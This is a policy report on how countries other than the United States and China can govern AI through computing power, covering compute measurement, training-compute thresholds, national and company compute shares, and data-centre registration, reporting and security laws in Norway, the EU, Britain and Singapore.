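# Compute governance options for middle powers

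## What is compute governance, and which countries are middle powers?

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or information about it, to oversee how artificial intelligence is developed and used. "Compute" refers both to the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and to the chips and data centres that supply it. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Companies in these two countries also train nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Other governments still have some influence over the technology. A few have firms in their countries that are essential for making advanced chips, others have data centres on their soil, and some are large customers. Writers on AI policy call many of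 these countries "middle powers", though they disagree about which ones the term covers.

### Measuring compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. Computing capacity, or how much computing a stock of chips can do per second, is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

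H100-equivalents rate chips by arithmetic performance alone, but the speed at which a model answers users also depends on memory and on the links between chips. When Epoch AI took these into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute as usually measured. Totals in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how fast a country's ability to run models is growing.

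Getting from chips to FLOP takes one multiplication. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a family of models of that name, follows the method in the European Union's guidelines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of running time × peak speed per chip × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^26 in just under five months. An inspector can count the chips and look up their peak speed, but running time and utilisation appear in the operator's logs. An outsider who has only the chip count can therefore work out what a data centre could have trained, but can tell little about what it actually trained. The total also depends on what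 is included. The Thomson developers, for example, counted as a separate block 32 chips that did no training and only scored the model's answers while it learned.

In training, a developer sets a model's internal values by having it process large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model produces a great many answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute over the year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for experiments and less for final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, the runs that produced its released models took less than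 a quarter of its compute.

### The case for governing AI through hardware

The standard form of the argument comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It compares compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people that an AI developer also needs. Anyone who obtains a data set, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object, and while one user occupies it, others can't use it.

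They conclude from this that four properties make compute governable. Large installations are detectable, because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size needs permits and a grid connection. Access can be withheld, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user. Algorithms are harder to restrict; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute can also be counted, using the arithmetic above. Finally, very few companies supply it. When the paper was written, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and the American company Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Nvidia now has more competition. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed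 chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. ASML is still the only maker of its most advanced machines. The plainest reason compute governance concerns governments other than those of the US and China is that TSMC and ASML are based elsewhere.

Governments normally regulate how people use a product and leave its ingredients alone. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute, an ingredient of AI, because the use of AI is hard to police. A single copy of a trained model runs on modest hardware, and a thief who steals the file can run it anywhere, so a rule that applies only after release may come too late. This argument is strongest for very dangerous models and weakest for everything else. They also acknowledge that compute governance has limits and risks. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. A narrow model, for instance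 in biology, can be dangerous even if it uses little compute. Monitoring threatens privacy and commercial secrets, and controls on chips give buyers a reason to smuggle them or build their own. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing.

A government can use compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing what, for example through a rule that cloud companies report very large training jobs. Allocation means changing who gets compute, as Britain does with its AI Research Resource, a public facility meant to narrow the gap between academics and large companies. Enforcement means using the hardware to stop breaches of the rules. One proposal is to limit how many chips can be networked together, so that a buyer could run ordinary jobs but could not assemble a cluster big enough for a frontier model. A reporting rule requires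 legal authority over the cloud company, a public facility requires a budget, and a networking limit requires the cooperation of the chip's designer, which is usually an American company.

### How a training-compute threshold works

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty begins. The developer adds up the compute for a model, or estimates it in advance, and if the total exceeds the threshold, it must do what the law requires, such as notifying an authority or testing for dangerous capabilities. Thresholds are attractive because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The legal effect of exceeding a threshold varies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's figure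 of 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk that the company may contest, while South Korea's figure of 10^26 is one of three conditions that must all hold.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 for a reporting rule in October 2023, since revoked, no publicly known model had reached it. By mid-2026, Epoch AI put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26, and compute for frontier language models was growing roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier training compute grows tenfold in about seventeen months, so a threshold that initially exceeds every model soon covers models behind the frontier too.

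The other problem is that thresholds based on training compute do not count inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds this gap in the EU, American and British regimes. South Korea and California, which the paper's comparison omits, also set their thresholds in training compute. A developer can now make a model more capable after training by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. Ansari concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen but not enough on their own, which seems right. Replacements are not ready, because although fifteen of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference already have commercial technology behind them, Ansari rates none as adequate against a capable state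 that wants to evade it.

### Who counts as a middle power?

Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models when they are created, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them. A country meets the first condition if no developer headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026, according to published estimates. France and Canada are the boundary cases because Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold.

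The test is clear, but its fixed threshold will also become outdated. Mistral could cross 10^26 and still trail the leaders by a wide margin, yet France would no longer be a middle power under the literal wording. The test is also hard to apply to the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but Schwab and colleagues still count the country as a middle power, presumably because DeepMind's American parent controls it.

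Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, first defined middle powers by wealth, as "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". This phrase can mean either the richest economies or nearly all the rich ones. His essay for AI Frontiers, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), uses the G20 without the US and China as a shorthand. By February 2026, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published by Carnegie and the Foundation for American Innovation, instead described them as nations with significant institutional and industrial capacity but no ability to develop frontier AI. This is close to Schwab and colleagues' definition in excluding countries that can develop frontier AI, but it also requires an industrial base that many rule-making countries do not have.

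*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, uses the term most broadly of the three. It defines a middle power as any country that cannot compete with the United States and China but aims to influence how AI develops. Its table lists sixteen countries and the EU, but no African countries.

| Country | Schwab and colleagues | Leicht's G20 shorthand | Chatham House |
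|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, as a boundary case | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes, as a boundary case | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Fits the wording, absent from the table |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No, though its wealth might fit the longer wording | Yes |

Some writers use "middle power" even more broadly. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, applies it to major, small and non-great powers alike, so it means little more than "not a superpower".

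Much of this disagreement comes from differences in purpose. Leicht looks for countries with something to trade with Washington or Beijing, Schwab and colleagues map who writes rules, and Chatham House studies national plans for technological independence. None of them set out to identify who has influence over the hardware, so the Netherlands, Malaysia and Norway are missing from Chatham House's table and have no separate entries among Schwab and colleagues' twenty jurisdictions. A better definition for compute keeps the condition that a middle power has no frontier developer but broadens the other criteria. Under this definition, a middle power is a country or bloc, other than the United States and China, that trains no frontier models but has some weight as a supplier, host, market or rule-maker. France, Canada, Kenya and the Emirates all qualify, for quite different reasons.

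### Suppliers, hosts and markets

A supplier country provides chips or something that chipmakers need. A host has the data centres on its territory, whoever owns them. A market buys AI services that companies have built and often run elsewhere. These countries can act at different stages. A supplier can refuse a sale before the chip exists, a host can inspect or license data centres where chips are installed, and a market can set conditions only once there is a product to sell. Many countries hold more than one of these positions.

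The Netherlands is the clearest example of a supplier. ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, gives the Dutch government what Chatham House calls a bargaining chip, but also exposes it to foreign pressure. South Korea is both a supplier, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the high-speed memory that AI processors need, and a rule-maker, because it has a binding AI statute. Chatham House also reports a South Korean plan, announced in June 2025, to invest $75 billion in AI that depends on no foreign company or government. If a Korean developer reached the frontier, South Korea would no longer be a middle power.

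Malaysia and Norway are mainly hosts. Malaysia has drawn foreign-owned data centres to the state of Johor, next to Singapore, and Norway offers hydroelectric power and a cold climate. Energy may be such countries' greatest source of leverage, and Chatham House thinks it plausible that power supply will be the main limit on AI by 2030. But a host's authority over a data centre doesn't cover everything inside it. The operator may be a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale, and its customer may be an AI developer in California. Even the Emirates, which have abundant capital and cheap energy, rely on Nvidia and OpenAI for their flagship site in Abu Dhabi.

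India's main source of leverage is its market, though it also has data centres and a $1.25 billion national AI programme. It is unclear how much leverage a market provides. A developer will accept costly rules if it expects to earn more in that market than they cost. The EU long relied on this, but Leicht argues that this approach has recently been failing. If he is right about a bloc as rich as the EU, India should not assume that its number of users will give it enough leverage.

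Kenya has an even smaller market, and its influence comes mostly from rule-making and diplomacy. It was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, according to the policy journal InterMedia, and Schwab and colleagues count its draft AI bill among the most demanding in their sample. Tech Policy Press' *Africa is writing AI rules faster than the world notices* lists Kenya among the early adopters with "limited market gravity". Kenya has few advanced chips to withhold, and a foreign developer that disliked the bill would lose little by leaving.

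## How much AI compute does a middle power have, and who controls it?

A government must count the data centres on its territory before it can inspect, license or bargain over them. It also needs to know who controls them, because a site's operator, its owner and the customers who rent its chips may come from three different countries, none of them the host. Several public datasets help with these questions, but their results for the same country differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

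### Territory, operator and chip vendor

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) splits compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that run the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. A country can do well on one level and badly on another. For example, if the French company OVHcloud runs a site in France on Nvidia chips, the site is French by territory and operator but American by vendor.

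Which level matters most depends on what the government is worried about. A country that fears losing access to computing gains some security from having data centres at home, whoever runs them, though it also has to meet their demand for electricity, water and land. A country worried about foreign interference gains little from a domestic data centre if the operator is foreign.

Hawkins and colleagues took a census of nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and three are much smaller European firms (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine have 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. The researchers found AI chips in 132 of these regions, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries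 have hardware for training models, and the other nine have only hardware suited to inference. Brazil is the only host in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Hawkins and colleagues assign the highest degree of sovereignty to countries where domestically owned providers run data centres on home soil. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries in the census qualify.

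A census of cloud regions is a poor measure of computing capacity, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The census found 27 AI-equipped regions in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China, which would put the EU first. Yet NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, drawing on Epoch AI's data on large clusters, gives the EU under 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75 per cent. The census also leaves out smaller local providers and anything that is not a public cloud, such as government supercomputers and data centres that developers build for their own use, so a country with one large national machine and no big cloud provider would score zero.

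Few middle powers differ at the vendor level, because Nvidia designed most of the chips in the census. They also have little room to switch vendors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

A company's nationality is also weaker evidence of government control than the word "sovereignty" suggests. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare where firms in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where they do the work. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither the headquarters nor the location of the work is enough on its own to establish government control.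 This also applies to data centres, where a government has more authority over a domestic operator than over a foreign one but may still not know what the operator's customers are doing.

Hawkins and colleagues' test has no level for those customers, which is its most serious gap for a host country. NDTV cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced American chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. Such arrangements are common enough to affect national totals. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China got about a fifth of its AI compute in November 2026 by renting it remotely, particularly in Southeast Asia. For compute suitable for training the most advanced models, the share was about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. A Malaysian register that listed only owners and operators would not show who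 uses the chips, which is what interests Washington most.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States?

The most detailed evidence on operators comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They searched 193 countries and found 775 data centre projects in 123 of them, excluding the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When that found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took no facts from the AI summaries and checked every entry by hand against news reports, company material and government announcements. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

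Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Few projects had published a chip count, so they weighted each project by its reported investment. The total was $360 billion across existing and planned projects.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
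|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate less than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the investment because they tend to be larger. Their share is even higher among projects with a reported AI use. American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, compared with eight for Chinese companies. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese operators.

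The projects without a known operator, in the last row of the table, make these shares uncertain. American companies' share of investment would be 48 per cent if they ran none of these projects and 84 per cent if they ran all of them. The share for domestic operators could likewise be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent. Among investments with a known operator, the American share is about 75 per cent, but there is no strong reason to assume the same for the rest, many of which are planned sites that may not have chosen an operator yet. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, which could reflect real independence or just incomplete reporting.

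They also estimate that the US government could claim some legal authority over about 76 per cent of the world's compute. They add the 54 per cent of capacity that the market research firm Synergy locates in the United States to 48 per cent of the 46 per cent located elsewhere. Synergy's figure covers all hyperscale data centres, not only those used for AI, and a US claim might not prevail over the host country's own law.

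Investment is a poor proxy for compute. Richardson and colleagues point out that large buyers get discounts and that labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others. A bigger problem is that announced investment figures do not always cover the same things. In Epoch AI's table of large clusters, the Saudi company DataVolt's $5 billion agreement for a 1.5-gigawatt campus comes to about $3.3 million per megawatt. A planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia B200 chips has an estimated hardware cost of $6.6 billion for 262 megawatts, or about $25 million per megawatt. The Saudi figure is very unlikely to include a full set of chips. Ranking the two projects by investment would place them close together, even though the Saudi site would have nearly six times the power.

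Chips have become roughly 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A dollar spent in 2024 bought nearly three times as much computing as a dollar spent in 2020, but the dataset adds spending from both years together.

The search question may also have skewed the sample. It was about sovereign projects and partnerships with large companies, which probably favours projects that governments announce with a famous foreign partner over ordinary commercial sites. The data are also out of date, because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and companies bought most of today's chips after the researchers stopped collecting. The finding that foreign operators run much of the valuable infrastructure outside the United States is still the best available, and it fits the dominance of American cloud companies everywhere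 else in the data, but the exact figure of 48 per cent is much less certain.

### National and company shares

Epoch AI counts chips instead of money, with separate estimates for where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them.

It uses customs records and domestic production figures to determine where compute is located. The American share of compute acquired since 2022 is 72 per cent and the Chinese share, including chips China makes itself, is about 10 per cent, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Their share of new compute is also falling. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The remaining 22 per cent in that half-year includes China's share.

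Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An 18 per cent share for all countries outside the United States and China would be 3.6 million, though the true figure for that date is probably a little higher because the American share was smaller in earlier years. Google alone owned roughly five million, so it probably owned more AI compute than all these countries, including the middle powers, hosted together. Google also owned some of the compute they hosted.

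Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. These figures are based on the owner's nationality, not the chips' location, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a company may build data centres outside its home country. The dataset excludes smuggled chips. Apart from a group for Chinese buyers, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* identifies only American owners, so a Norwegian or Indian official could not use it to work out how much compute their own companies hold.

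At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had access to less than half of the world's supply. Other companies' models, open models that anyone can run, and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds used much of the rest. A building full of AI chips may therefore have nothing to do with frontier models. But a host cannot rule out frontier work from the owner's name, because the owner may rent out the whole site. Anthropic, for example, rents all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

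Customs records are least reliable for trading hubs. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Subtracting Malaysia's recorded exports from its imports would therefore have overstated the compute in Malaysia by about $3 billion. Customs totals also may not identify the buyer. Imports of advanced chips from Taiwan visibly shifted Australia's trade balance in early 2026, but Murphy (2026), in *Who is importing mountains of AI chips?*, could only suggest likely importers, such as Microsoft, Amazon or regional data centre companies.

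The cluster data behind many older figures have other gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, put the US share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Pilz and colleagues warned that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since many can be used remotely. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because Epoch AI can verify only some of the systems there.

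Careless use of this table has produced some odd rankings. One on the data-visualisation site Voronoi puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, more than chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It probably counts planned sites. Epoch AI's table has a rough entry of 20 million for a five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, planned for 2030, and another 2.5 million for a project that is part of the same campus. Plans can also go wrong, and Richardson and colleagues found reported setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or a shortage of customers, in 12 per cent of the projects they studied. The share was 30 per cent in Malaysia and 25 per cent in France and the Netherlands.

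The number of data centres in a country is also a poor measure of its AI compute. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2025 that give Germany 529 data centres, Britain 523 and China 449. Ranking the three by chips would produce a different order.

Even a good estimate soon goes out of date. The compute that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, if a country's imports stay flat, its share of new compute will more than halve in a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's compute in 2031 and that the rest of the world, outside the United States and China, will have about 11 per cent. It counts almost 24 gigawatts of very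 large planned projects in that second group, compared with 21 gigawatts for all of Europe.

### From megawatts to FLOP

For a single site, the easiest number to find is often its power capacity. A government can turn this into a rough chip count, and then into the time the site would need to reach a training-compute threshold:

number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including servers and cooling

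The training-compute formula, turned round, then gives the time: divide the threshold by the chips' combined speed at the expected utilisation.

A 100-megawatt site can hold about 70,000 H100s, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers, networking and cooling. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40 per cent utilisation, they perform 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second in total. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four days and South Korea's 10^26 in about 41.

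The H100 is no longer the typical new chip. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that the newer B300 made up most of the compute Nvidia was selling. Published figures are firmer for the closely related B200. Epoch AI's entry for the planned Oracle cluster implies 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second and about 2 kilowatts per B200. The same site would hold fewer B200s than H100s but have more total compute.

| 100-megawatt site | H100 | B200 |
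|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, all included | 1.4 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Number of chips | about 70,000 | about 50,000 |
| Peak speed per chip (16-bit) | 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Site speed at 40% utilisation | 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Time to 10^25 FLOP | about 4 days | about 2.6 days |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP | about 41 days | about 26 days |
| Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 7 months | just over 4 months |

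The last row is the size of the largest known training run as of mid-2026. A 100-megawatt site could match that run if it had enough time and a network connecting all its chips. The site would still have only about 5% of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100's peak speed nearly doubles with 8-bit numbers, the format used to calculate H100-equivalents, so the site of 70,000 would reach 10^26 operations in about 21 days at the same utilisation. A government that wants a cautious estimate should use the shorter time.

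The conversion is roughly consistent with OpenAI's disclosed capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The table implies 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for a site full of H100s and about 0.9 for one full of B200s, so 1.1 is about right for OpenAI's mix of old and new chips. The check is not fully independent because Epoch AI also started from power, but a separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending was broadly similar.

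The conversion is also useful for checking announcements. The French company Sesterce said it would put 500,000 chips into 600 megawatts of data centres in eastern France by 2028. That allows 1.2 kilowatts per chip, which is too little even for H100s and far too little for the newer chips it would presumably buy. Epoch AI's researchers noticed the mismatch, trusted the power figure and entered 300,000 chips instead. Many other chip counts in their table are also derived from power capacity, so officials can't use those counts to confirm a site's power.

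A site that draws only a few megawatts can train a model to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s, which need 4.5 megawatts, or about 1,500 B200s, which need 3 megawatts. A national survey that covered only the giant campuses would miss sites able to train a model above the threshold.

Power capacity gives an upper limit on a site's AI compute. Some of the power may go to servers that don't run AI, the grid connection may be larger than the current load, and later phases may not have been built. Power capacity can show that a site is too small for a given training run but, like a chip count, it cannot show that a run took place.

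### A checklist for governments

A useful national assessment would record seven things for each site.

| Item | What the government needs to know | What public data offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type, number and installation date | National estimates from trade data; site counts that often rest on power |
| Power | Grid connection, and the load from AI chips | Announced capacity, often including later phases |
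| Operator | Who runs the site or sells its cloud services | Good for the largest clouds, missing for many other projects |
| Owner | The ultimate parent of whoever owns the chips, and of whoever owns the building | Good for American hyperscalers, poor for smaller companies |
| Tenants | Who rents the chips, including through intermediaries, and for what | Occasional press reports |
| Contracts | Length, exclusivity, resale rights, and grounds for ending service | Almost nothing |
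| Off switch | Who can cut the electricity, close an account or shut down the whole site | Almost nothing |

A government can do better than outside researchers on the first four. Its grid company knows how much power a site draws, its customs service has declarations that name the importer, and its company register may name the parent company. Combining these records is tedious, but it would let the government answer most of the questions that Murphy could only guess at for Australia.

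It is harder to find out who rents the chips, on what terms, and who can switch them off, because private companies hold this information, and sometimes it is split among several of them. For the data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's notes describe a plan in which Oracle would lease the cluster and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI, with the developer Crusoe also involved. If asked who controls the chips, any one of these companies might honestly give an answer that is only partly right. A host country that wants to know who is training a model needs to identify the last company in this chain.

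The US government may soon hold some of this information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes an American rule of November 2026 that requires data centres with covered chips to check who owns or controls their customers. Unless host governments collect the same information, Washington could end up knowing more about the tenants of a data centre in Johor than the Malaysian government does. In the same month, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would cover the top two rows of the checklist but not the tenants.

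The contracts deserve a close reading even when the operator promises local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys the "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments. It finds that these products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often only change how a country depends on foreign suppliers. For instance, local staff might run the building while the software that manages the chips still needs updates from abroad.

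Who can switch off a data center depends on what needs to stop. The host government can usually order the grid company to cut the power, but this would also disrupt any hospital or bank that relies on computers in the same building. The operator can close one customer's account and leave the others running, possibly from another continent. The chip vendor can withhold support and replacements, but installed chips would keep working for some time. To stop one dangerous training run, the host government needs either the operator's cooperation or its own technicians with access to the controls. It should find out in advance who holds the administrator accounts, which country they work in, and whether anyone on its own territory could act if they refused.

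## What can a country require under its own law?

A government that wants to know about a data centre's tenants, contracts and off switches usually needs a law that compels companies to answer. It can base such a law on territory, which covers the building, the power supply and the company running the site, whatever that company's nationality. Malaysia could therefore regulate a training run in Johor even if nobody in the country ever buys the model. A government can also set conditions on access to its market, which apply to AI models wherever they were trained. European countries could apply such conditions to a model trained entirely in Texas if its developer offers it in Europe.

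### Registration, energy reports and customer records

Norway already has detailed data centre rules in force under *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), a regulation by Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, the digitalisation ministry. Since January 2025, anyone opening a data centre of at least 0.5 megawatts has had to register first with Nkom, the communications authority. Existing operators had until July 2025 to register. Operators must state where the site is, what services they offer, how much power they have contracted for and which Norwegian public bodies are customers. They must report changes within two weeks, and breaches can cost them up to 5 per cent of turnover.

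The threshold is low enough that the register should include almost any site that could realistically train a model using 10^25 FLOP. Half a megawatt supports about 360 H100s, which would take more than two years to reach that total at 40 per cent utilisation. B200s drawing the same power would take about 17 months.

Norway requires operators to estimate what share of their electricity will go to mining cryptocurrency, but not to report how many AI chips they have or whether anyone trains models on them. Requiring a similar estimate for AI training would probably take only an amendment to the regulation.

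The EU's reporting duty is mainly about energy. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, and a follow-up regulation from 2024 require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report annually to a European database. They report their electricity and water use, reuse of waste heat, share of renewable energy, and general figures on server capacity and data traffic. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Authorities publish national and EU totals but keep each site's figures confidential. A sudden rise in one site's electricity use might make an official suspect a new AI cluster, but the official could not easily tell from an annual total whether the chips were training a model or answering chatbot users.

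In July 2026, Norway added a duty that comes closer to what compute governance needs. CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says operators must now keep current names and contact details for their customers and know where in the building each customer's equipment is. They must disclose this information to Nkom, the security services or the police under certain conditions. The government was concerned about crime and espionage. Its strategy chapter, *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, describes foreign states posing as legitimate businesses to rent servers in Norwegian data centres, then using them to attack targets in Norway and abroad. The government's consultation paper, *Forslag til endringer i datasenterforskriften* (2025), compares data centres with banks, which also need special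 regulation.

These records would help an investigator who already had a suspect. An agency using the new power has to specify which customers it is asking about, so it can't request the full list and look for AI developers. Under the consultation proposal, the police could demand the details only if they needed them to stop or prevent an offence, and training a large model is not an offence in Norway. The operator's records may also list only a cloud company that rents the chips on to a developer, and not the developer itself.

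### Security duties and inspection

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Despite this status, the UK Government acknowledges in a policy paper that data centres still have no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce such requirements, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise compliance. The bill was still before Parliament on 24 November 2026, when the House of Commons considered amendments from the Lords, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would apply to foreign operators that deliver a service in Britain. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as 1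 megawatt of IT load for ordinary data centres and 10 megawatts for those that a company runs only for its own use.

The higher threshold leaves a gap for AI. A developer training its own models in its own building could stay just under 10 megawatts, run about 7,000 H100s and reach 10^25 FLOP in six weeks. The bill's drafters were worried about hospitals and banks losing service, so this isn't really a fault in the bill, but a government cannot assume that a cyber security law will also cover the sites that matter for AI.

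Singapore has a similar gap. Its Digital Infrastructure Bill, passed on 7 October 2026, requires data centres to hold a data centre licence from 3 megawatts and a more demanding infrastructure licence from 10 megawatts. Cloud companies also need the infrastructure licence if they average at least S$100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres cross the 10-megawatt or revenue threshold. The authorities could ask about AI training in the detailed rules, which they have yet to write, but they would have to justify the question under the law's aims of security, resilience and energy efficiency.

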